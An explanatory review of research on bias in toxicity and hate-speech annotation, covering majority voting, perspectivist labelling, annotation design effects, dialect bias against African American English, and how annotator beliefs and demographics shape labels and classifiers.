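Many statistical methods for cleaning labels make the same assumption, that each item has one true label. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats each recorded label as a draw from p(y_ij | z_i, a_j), where z_i is the hidden true label of item i and a_j is a set of error rates for annotator j. It estimates the true labels and the error rates together. The estimates can show that one annotator is more lenient than the rest, but the method corrects for this leniency as an error. Because it allows only one true label per item, it cannot represent "I hate boomers" as having two acceptable labels.

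The argument is sound for some questions. Plank accepts it for "Is 'learn' a verb?" and "What is the capital of Italy?", on which people nearly always agree. Crowdsourcing also attracts spam and careless work, and comparing several people's answers is an easy way to catch both.

### When the majority is the biased party

Plank objects that many questions about language have more than one right answer. In one of her examples, someone asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." An annotator who has to record this as a yes or a no could defend either. She also cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study of natural language inference (the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another), which found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), the disagreement in that study persisted as the researchers collected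 more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, object to calling a dissenting annotator biased. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate's average value and the true value, while in ordinary speech it means prejudice against a person or group. If a project treats the average label as the truth, anyone who regularly departs from it is statistically biased by definition, but they need not be prejudiced, and the majority may be. For example, if four annotators flag the birthday post described earlier and a fifth recognises it as affectionate, the fifth label is the furthest from the average even though it is the closest to what the writer meant.

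Fleisig and colleagues show that an annotator's distance from the majority is poor evidence of prejudice. Dissenters can still be wrong, and an annotator who excuses racist jokes may also be far from the average. A project therefore needs other evidence of prejudice, such as the annotator's reasons or the judgement of people who know the community.

Annotators also sometimes disagree because they have to guess at facts the project never gave them. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey that asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, what would help with confusing assignments. Over half wanted more context, and over two-thirds believed that knowing the purpose of the labels would help.

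Chew and colleagues propose a test of whether each item in a dataset has a single correct label. They applied it to 500 inference items that four annotators had labelled with written reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. If the items were simply hard, some items should draw rejections from every judge. If the annotators had different standards, rejections should depend on who was judging and whose label it was.

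A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, and 0.23 between particular pairs of labeller and judge. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better than a single truth. The figures look more like a mixture of the two, because the items mattered nearly as much as the judges, and there were only four judges. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a mental shortcut or the same training, so the test gives evidence of legitimate variation but doesn't prove it.

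### Policies that need one answer

A platform must either keep or remove a post, and its users will expect it to treat similar posts alike. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) accept that hate speech has no single objective definition, but argue that a dataset may still need to apply one. They distinguish two ways of collecting labels. *Descriptive* annotation asks people for their own views, like a detailed opinion survey. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them to set their views aside and apply written guidelines. In their view, most projects have not deliberately chosen either, leaving their datasets unreliable both as surveys and as applications of a rule.

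They tested the contrast by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech set out in detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
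|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than asking for opinions, so a project that gives annotators two sentences on hate speech is probably still collecting opinions. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one.

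Prescriptive annotation keeps the traditional idea of a right label, but the guidelines determine that label, whatever the majority says. If the guidelines protect every age group, labelling "I hate boomers" as "not hate speech" is an error even if four out of five annotators do it. Such errors are label bias if they follow a pattern by social group. Under descriptive annotation, the same label is a correct record of what an annotator thinks. The dataset can still be biased if it leaves out some of the people it is meant to describe, or if something distorted their answers.

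Guidelines don't remove the choice of values, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever writes them decides which belief the labels will express, and may overlook people with little power. No guidelines cover every post, so annotators use their own judgement for the rest. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline supports each label. This would help a project tell whether an annotator overlooked a rule or interpreted it differently.

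### What a majority vote does to a minority

Suppose that a group makes up 20% of the annotator pool and that the project picks people at random for each post. With n annotators per post, the probability that members of the group form the majority is the sum of

C(n, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For three annotators, this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

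| Annotators per post | Nobody from the group | Group forms the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 3.3% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 1.2% |

Adding annotators makes it more likely that someone from a minority group will see a post but less likely that the group will decide its label. A project that adds annotators to reduce noise also loses the judgements of a minority that consistently disagrees, because a larger panel outvotes them just as it outvotes independent mistakes. In small samples, however, many items will be labelled only by annotators from the largest social groups, as *Who and What?* (2026), a study of offensive and hateful language, notes.

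The table assumes that the group always votes one way and everyone else votes the other. A minority has more influence when other people are divided. Suppose everyone in the group would flag a post, and so would 30% of other people. A panel of five then flags it 39% of the time, compared with 16% if the group's members voted like everyone else. But only 44% of the whole pool would flag the post, so the chance that a majority will flag it falls towards zero as the panel grows.

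The effect on a real dataset depends on how often the groups differ. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a system that predicts how a chosen "jury" of annotators would vote. Changing the jury's composition altered 14% of the system's toxicity classifications.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

*Perspectivism* is the view that differences between annotators are information worth keeping. Researchers distinguish weak and strong versions but define them differently. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), weak perspectivism may give annotators unequal weight but still produces one label per item. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), the weak version preserves every annotator's label, and the strong version also uses the disagreement to train and evaluate models.

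The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the distribution of labels. If a share q of annotators flag a post and the model gives "hate speech" the probability p, the penalty becomes

−[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)].

For "I hate boomers", q is 0.8 and the penalty is lowest when p is also 0.8. A majority label would set q to 1 and push the model towards certainty. This method's weakness is that a few annotators give a poor estimate of q. If 80% of a population would flag the post, the share in a random panel of five has a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a panel of 100. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative distribution would need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. They mention a study that recruited 641, but for only 15 texts.

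A second approach is to predict each annotator's label separately. Xu and Jurgens explain that some models process the text once and then use a separate output layer for each annotator, while others represent each annotator by a list of numbers learned from their past labels. The second method works better when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few examples. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that such models match, and sometimes beat, models trained on majority votes. It also reports that the improvement often comes from learning individuals' habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group, which is a reason not to assume that one woman's label can stand in for another's.

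The third approach is to weight annotators so that the pool matches the population, as Eckman and colleagues did in their simulation. This doesn't help a group that makes up 20% of both the pool and the population, because its weight is 1 and the majority still outvotes it. Many targets of hate speech are minorities in the population too, so even a perfectly representative pool would not protect them. Giving them more weight would require a different argument, for instance that they know more about the language or have more to lose. Fleisig and colleagues make both points against simple averaging.

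With all three methods, a forum still has to decide what to do about a post that 40% of people find hateful. It can set a threshold, follow the judgement of the group the post targets or let each reader choose a filter, but the labels don't determine which of these is right. Fleisig and colleagues also observe that even when researchers have trained a model on annotators' disagreement, they lack good ways to judge its single output except by comparing it with a majority label.

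### Where the dispute stands

The surveys of 2026 mostly support the critics of a single right label, at least for tasks like judging toxicity. Xu and Jurgens, who cover more than 120 works, describe a shift from removing disagreement to predicting it. Munir and colleagues call majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. Their claim is too broad for questions with a checkable answer, but the arithmetic of voting supports it where groups consistently differ. Munir and colleagues also report that many AI teams resist diverse annotator pools for fear that subjectivity will make their models harder to reproduce.

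Researchers have not settled which tasks have a single right answer. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* calls the boundary poorly defined and points to disagreement even in part-of-speech tagging and medical diagnosis. Khurana and colleagues argue for also distinguishing texts that are ambiguous from texts that people understand but judge differently. "I will take this bitch out" could be a threat against a woman or a plan to walk a dog, and more context would settle which. People who fully understand "I hate boomers" can still disagree about whether it is hate speech, whatever the context, because they define hate speech differently. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and found that researchers still pay too little attention to this difference when they evaluate models.

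Xu and Jurgens point out that most evaluations of fairness in this field describe how predictions differ between groups of annotators, but don't say which differences are acceptable. These evaluations can therefore show who disagrees with whom, but not whose labels are biased.

### Instructions and the order of questions

An annotator's answer also depends on how the task is designed. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025) calls the bias from this design instruction bias, and distinguishes it from annotator bias and from cultural bias, in which a task assumes one society's norms. The three can combine, for example when annotators from similar backgrounds follow narrow guidelines to label a dialect that none of them speaks.

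The stated purpose of a question can change the answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators judged facts, such as whether an outfit fit a description, and others judged whether the same outfit broke a dress code that banned clothing of that description. The second group was less likely to report a violation than the first was to report the banned features, perhaps because they were thinking about the consequences for the wearer.

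The layout of the screen also affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a task. Each version used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and collected three labels per tweet.

| How annotators answered | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
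| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The share labelled as hate speech was a quarter higher in one version than in another, although the tweets and definitions were the same. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks.

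They then trained a classifier on each set of labels and tested it on labels from all five versions of the task. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.77, against 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. The effect on the models was smaller than the effect on the labels. Models also did no better on test labels from their own version of the task, so they had not simply learned that version's peculiarities.

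The order of the posts also affects annotators' judgements. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reviews evidence that annotators rate a tweet as less hateful if they have just seen a worse one. They also become slightly less likely to flag anything as a session goes on.

Effects such as fatigue are systematic, but they cause label bias only if they affect some groups' posts more than others'. If a team labels posts forum by forum and leaves one community's forum until last, tired annotators will flag that community's posts less often. Shuffling the posts spreads the effect evenly across forums. The overall rate of flagged posts may still be wrong, but the comparison between groups will be more reliable.

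### Pay and the fear of rejection

Crowd workers often depend on a client's approval to get paid. Munir and colleagues report that in the Global South, the threat of non-payment leads workers to suppress their own cultural judgement and guess what the client wants. If many of them guess the same thing, their labels will agree closely without reflecting what anyone thinks, and a quality check based on agreement would wrongly pass them.

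Higher pay alone may not help. Beck's review finds that it attracts more work but doesn't clearly improve the labels, and that bonuses for good performance have mixed results. Bonuses also require a measure of performance, and Beck notes that without known correct answers, clients have to rely on imperfect signs such as speed or agreement with the majority. Rewarding agreement gives an annotator with a minority view a financial reason to hide it.

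Pay can also distort the information used for weighting. In an experiment that Beck describes, a screening survey asked people whether they had an autistic child. About twice as many said yes when the task was open only to such parents. If a project recruits people by identity and then weights their labels by that self-reported identity, it may give some people's labels the wrong weight.

### Suggestions from a model

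Many projects now show annotators a model's label and ask them to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers marked themes such as vaccine hesitancy in 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels, either listed below the text or already highlighted among the answers. Five people labelled each quotation in each condition.

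The workers tended to adopt the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions, 78 with a list and 66 with highlighted answers, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were useful. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they had probably not stopped reading.

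When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to score the models, measured performance rose significantly because the suggestions had moved the labels closer to the models' own answers. The experiment concerned themes in conversation rather than offensiveness and did not measure bias against social groups. But if a model regularly flags harmless posts in a particular dialect, annotators who tend to accept its suggestions could pass that bias into the new labels, and a test based on those labels would conceal it.

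Annotators defer to suggestions even on factual questions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), they checked emission figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports, and showed a weak tendency to leave errors in place to save effort. Beck, whose thesis includes the study, adds that they made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves. Annotators who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through, although they also changed more correct figures.

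## Experiments on who labels text as toxic

African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammatical rules, common among African Americans but not unique to them. Some of its everyday phrases sound rude to outsiders. In 2019, Perspective API gave the sentence "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect don't consider the phrase toxic. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used this example to introduce a study of the labels used to train such systems. The paper is the standard evidence of racial bias in annotation, though label bias and selection bias are hard to tell apart in it.

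### Dialect and the "offensive" label

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Crowd workers had labelled both. They sorted the roughly 25,000 tweets in the 2017 Davidson dataset into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and the roughly 100,000 in the 2018 Founta dataset into hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. Twitter accounts don't usually state a user's race, so the researchers estimated dialect. They used an existing model that calculates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be African American English (AAE) or "white-aligned" English. Its developers built it from census figures and 60 million tweets with known locations.

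Annotators associated AAE more with rudeness than with hatred. The probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. Correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in Davidson and 0.14 for "hateful" in Founta.

The researchers then trained a small neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. For each label, the table gives the share of tweets that the network gave that label, out of those that the annotators had not.

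| Training data | Label wrongly assigned | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | none | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both networks tended to flag harmless AAE tweets and miss toxic white-aligned ones. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have overlooked this, because the Davidson network was right about 94.3% of the AAE tweets and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. It probably did well on AAE because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and it did the same. The true rate of false alarms may also be higher than 46.3%, because the networks were scored against the annotators' own labels.

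On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the Davidson network gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. On 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. The second gap was probably smaller because many African Americans write in AAE only some of the time or not at all.

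These comparisons show bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues state this as an assumption, and say that testing it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms about profanity. The assumption is their intended distribution. It is reasonable for a platform that wants to stop people from abusing each other, but could be wrong for a children's forum that bans all swearing, if swear words are more common in one dialect's tweets.

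### What keyword searches can explain

The way researchers collected the tweets could have produced the correlation even if the two dialects are equally toxic. The tweets in the Davidson dataset came from a Twitter search for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of words used in hate speech. Many words on such lists also have innocent uses.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 tweets are offensive in each dialect. A keyword search finds 80 of the offensive AAE tweets and 20 harmless ones. Among the white-aligned tweets, it finds 40 offensive ones and 60 in which a listed word has an innocent meaning. If annotators label every tweet correctly, they label 80% of the collected AAE tweets and 40% of the white-aligned ones as offensive. The correlation between dialect and the "offensive" label is then 0.41, almost exactly what Sap and colleagues found.

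The Founta dataset is less exposed to this problem because its builders began with a random sample of tweets. But they then added tweets that contained Hatebase terms and expressed negative feelings, so selection could explain some of its correlation too.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the pattern was common by auditing five datasets, including the one Davidson had helped to build. They trained a simple classifier on each, using counts of words and short phrases, and ran it on tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE (1.1 million tweets) or in white-aligned English (14.5 million).

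| Training data | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The only label that a classifier gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy data, where most of the racist examples were anti-Muslim. Feminist and anti-racism activists annotated the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

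To allow for differences in vocabulary, the researchers repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. It appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. A classifier sensitive to context should have flagged it more often in white-aligned tweets. The Davidson classifier did label those tweets hate speech more often (64.5% against 57.8%), but it labelled over 99% of the tweets in both dialects either hate speech or offensive.

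This shows how a classifier can treat all users of a word the same way and still penalise one group more, because that group uses the word fifteen times as often. But the word is too rare to explain the whole disparity. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either the n-word or "bitch", the other word tested, those words could account for only about 3.3 of those points.

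Davidson and colleagues suspect that other listed words explain part of the remainder, and that the classifiers also learned to associate harmless features of AAE with abuse. One result supports the second explanation. Among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets hateful and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones, so something other than that word must have raised the scores. However, they had no correct labels for these tweets and could not rule out that the AAE tweets were more abusive.

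### Telling annotators the dialect

A second experiment by Sap and colleagues avoids the problem of selection by varying what annotators know about a tweet while keeping the tweet the same. They chose 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets and recruited three groups of workers on Mechanical Turk. A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. Five people in each group judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

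The table shows the answers for AAE tweets. For the average, "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| Question | What annotators considered | No | Maybe | Yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | text only | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| | dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| | likely race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | text only | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
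| | dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| | likely race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Knowing the dialect reduced the average rating for "offensive to anyone" by a fifth. For "offensive to you", only the group that considered the author's likely race differed significantly from the control group. The choice of question made a larger difference, since the control group's averages for the two questions were 0.22 apart.

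All three groups saw the same tweets, so selection can't explain why the ratings changed. The experiment therefore shows that labelling affects how offensive AAE appears in a dataset, but not how much of the original correlation comes from labelling or which group's labels were right. Annotators who knew the dialect may have understood the tweets better, but they may also have been anxious not to seem prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Three-quarters of the workers were white. Annotators may also have become more lenient towards real abuse, which the lower average rating can't rule out.

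Both faults therefore probably affected the Davidson dataset. The keyword search collected unusual samples of both dialects, and annotators who didn't know who was speaking judged AAE more harshly than those who did. The two experiments don't show which fault mattered more. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) are similarly cautious in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, saying that the priming result locates "part of the problem" in annotation. Measuring how much each fault contributed would require a random sample of tweets in each dialect, labelled both with and without information about the writer.

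### Beliefs and identities

Later experiments also gave all annotators the same posts, but looked at how ratings varied with who the annotators were. For the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in AAE, and five contained swear words. The categories did not overlap, so the AAE posts contained no swear words or slurs. The annotators also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including one that measures racist beliefs, such as the denial that racial inequality exists.

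Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). This belief scale accounted for about a third of the variation in annotators' average ratings, calculated by squaring the correlation. More conservative annotators also rated the posts as less racist (−0.44), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, averaging 3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

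The results for AAE were much weaker. Racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating the AAE posts as racist, accounting for less than 1% of the variation, and none of the measured beliefs or identities was significantly related to rating them as offensive. The paper's abstract reports the findings for anti-Black posts and AAE together without effect sizes, and later papers repeat them that way, so readers could easily assume they were similarly strong.

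The researchers had also expected white annotators to find AAE more offensive than Black annotators did, but they found no significant difference. Only about 83 of the 641 annotators were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result casts doubt on whether replacing white annotators with Black ones would be enough to remove a bias against the dialect.

The second study was closer to an ordinary annotation project. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rating each post. This time the AAE posts could contain swear words and reclaimed slurs. Conservatives rated these posts as significantly more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference in racism ratings was larger for posts containing the n-word with a final "a". Sap and colleagues suggest this may be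 because some people consider any mention of race racist. Together, the two studies suggest that annotators react more to particular words in AAE than to its grammar or spelling.

A comparison with Perspective API's scores on the same posts suggested that a deployed system's scores can agree more closely with some annotators' ratings than with others'. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers describe the comparison as a pilot.

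### From stereotypes to classifier errors

Prejudice may also affect labels when annotators read text about a group rather than text in its dialect. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) investigated this in three studies, first of individual annotators, then of a finished dataset, and then of classifiers trained on that dataset. The studies drew on a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth (whether they seem friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether they seem capable).

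In the first study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, liberals and women, on eight-point scales. Ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness measured warmth, and a rating of intelligence measured competence. The same people then read 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, and decided which were hate speech. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

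Participants labelled slightly more posts as hate speech when they considered the group competent. Each extra point of competence went with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Perceived competence had a stronger relationship with disagreement. The odds of disagreeing with other participants fell by about 25% for each extra point (the coefficient was −0.29, and e^−0.29 is about 0.75). The paper describes this as a 25.2% rise for every point lost, but the rise would be about 34%. Someone who disagreed with the others 40% of the time about one group would be expected to disagree about 33% of the time about a group they rated one point higher. Warmth had no significant effect on either measure.

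Davani and colleagues suggest that untrained annotators protect groups they respect and tend to overlook attacks on groups they don't. This fits the data, but the study measured annotators' existing beliefs without changing them, so a related attitude could be the cause.

The second study used the full collection from which those posts came, 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. The researchers had no record of these annotators' personal stereotypes, so they measured stereotypes in the language as a whole. They calculated how close the word for each group lies to lists of words about warmth and competence in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Annotators again agreed more about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as competent. But the majority labelled posts about these groups as hate speech less often, the opposite of what the first study found.

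The researchers offer two explanations for the reversal. The trained annotators were mostly young, educated liberals, whose training had made them alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Alternatively, posts on Gab may be more hateful about groups that people stereotype as less competent, in which case the labels could be correct. The first study avoided this second problem by using the same number of posts about each group. In the full collection, as with the keyword searches on Twitter, differences in the labels may reflect differences in the posts.

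For the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on random portions of the collection, 100 times each, and counted the errors on the rest. All three flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. Classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but hardly any that mentioned "Buddhist". Two of the three kinds missed more hate speech when the group was stereotyped as less competent, while the third missed more when the group was stereotyped as more competent.

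The studies show a similar pattern at each stage, but they don't prove that annotators' stereotypes caused the classifiers' errors. The people in the first study didn't label the data used in the third. The errors could also come from real differences in how often Gab users attack each group or, for the classifiers based on BERT, from associations learned in pre-training.

### How much demographics explain

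Researchers disagree about how much it would help to record annotators' age, gender and race and balance the pool accordingly, if these backgrounds affect their labels. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) supports the idea. In the study, 262 Americans, recruited in proportions matching the population by sex, age and race, each rated 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. On the same comments, Black annotators' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than white annotators', and ratings from people aged 60 to 64 were 0.31 points higher than those from the youngest adults. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

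Pei and Jurgens conclude that a classifier trained on white people's labels may underestimate how offensive Black people find a comment. This is compatible with the finding that classifiers overestimate the offensiveness of AAE. The first error concerns the reader's race and the second concerns the writer's dialect, so a classifier could make both.

*Who and What?* reanalysed the same ratings and found no overall effect of any demographic characteristic. The results may differ because Pei and Jurgens allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being generally stricter than others. Each person supplied about 50 ratings, and their analysis treated these as 50 independent pieces of evidence about the person's group. If annotators' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average for a group of 30 has a standard error of about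 0.11 points from this variation alone. Pei and Jurgens report a standard error of 0.045 for Black annotators.

The reanalysis is better designed because it gives each annotator a personal baseline. But its method also pushes small and uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so it could miss a real but modest difference. It also found no overall demographic effects in a second dataset, on hate speech, where the words in the posts again mattered more. It did find that hateful words affected the ratings of the Reddit comments more when the annotators were older.

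*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help predict an individual's labels. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The researchers took 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people and trained a model with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also shuffled people between groups at random.

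The real groups gave no significant improvement over the original model or the random groups. Average scores for women, for example, were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The groups may still label differently, since the original model had already learned from each person's own labels and may have had little left to learn from their group. The experiment also didn't include race, the characteristic at the centre of the debate about AAE. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) finds a strong demographic signal, especially for age, in the larger dataset these labels came from.

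A harder test is to predict the labels of people the model has never encountered. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, and 147,297 labels by 2,614 Americans on five tasks, including rating offensiveness and judging the safety of conversations with AI. The demographic characteristics were age, gender, race and education. When the model had already seen other labels by the same people, these characteristics improved its predictions a little, and an identifying number for each person improved them much more. For new people, demographics made almost no difference.

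To find out why, the researchers compared annotators with common and rare profiles. Demographic information helped the model mainly with annotators who had a unique combination of characteristics. The model had been using that combination to identify individuals, and had learned little about how demographic groups label text. The result held for all five tasks, although a model's failure to learn a pattern doesn't prove that the pattern is absent.

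These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a difference between groups can be too small to predict an individual's label but large enough to influence a dataset. Pei and Jurgens report a 0.29-point difference between Black and white annotators' average ratings. If individual ratings of a comment vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of one point, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Averaging thousands of ratings removes most of the individual variation but leaves the 0.29-point difference, so changing the racial make-up of the annotator pool would still shift the average label.

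The difference between groups also depends on whom the text is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators rated content aimed at their own group or at other groups. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but they rated content about Asian people as less toxic. The average difference between insiders and outsiders across all these posts could be small because the effects partly cancel out.

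*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that labels of sexism differed greatly by annotators' ethnicity but not by their gender. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator, so if white annotators flagged a tweet 30% of the time, Black annotators would flag it about 70% of the time. The content of the tweet still mattered more than who labelled it. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked for items that split annotators into opposing groups and linked these splits to ethnicity in every dataset it tested except one by Sap and colleagues.

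The evidence supports recruiting a varied pool of annotators and recording who gave each label. But for a project on anti-Black posts, a short questionnaire about attitudes to racism may be more informative than a question about race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators' beliefs were much more closely related to their ratings than their identity was.

### What newer systems do

The networks that Sap, Davidson and their colleagues trained in 2019 are obsolete, but a more recent test also found the disparity. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier based on BERT. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE text as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Like the earlier comparisons, these ratios indicate bias only if the two sets of text were equally toxic.

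In modern chat models, the bias can take a form that a test would miss if it only asked a model for its opinion of Black people. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and others in which language models produced fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but negative judgements when only the dialect suggested the writer's race. It also cites evidence that reward models, which help to train chatbots, tend to give standard English higher scores.

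*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examined how six language models continue real tweets in African American English (AAE). All six preferred continuations in standard English, and AAE's sentence structure triggered this preference more strongly than its other features did. This is a different fault from calling AAE toxic, and the experiment doesn't show that annotators caused it. The models could have learned the preference from web text in which standard English is far more common, without anyone labelling AAE as wrong.

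Current moderation systems still rely heavily on wording. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent models built for moderation. They used pairs of statements with similar wording but different uses, such as an attack containing a slur and a friendly use of the same slur. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful statements from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet.

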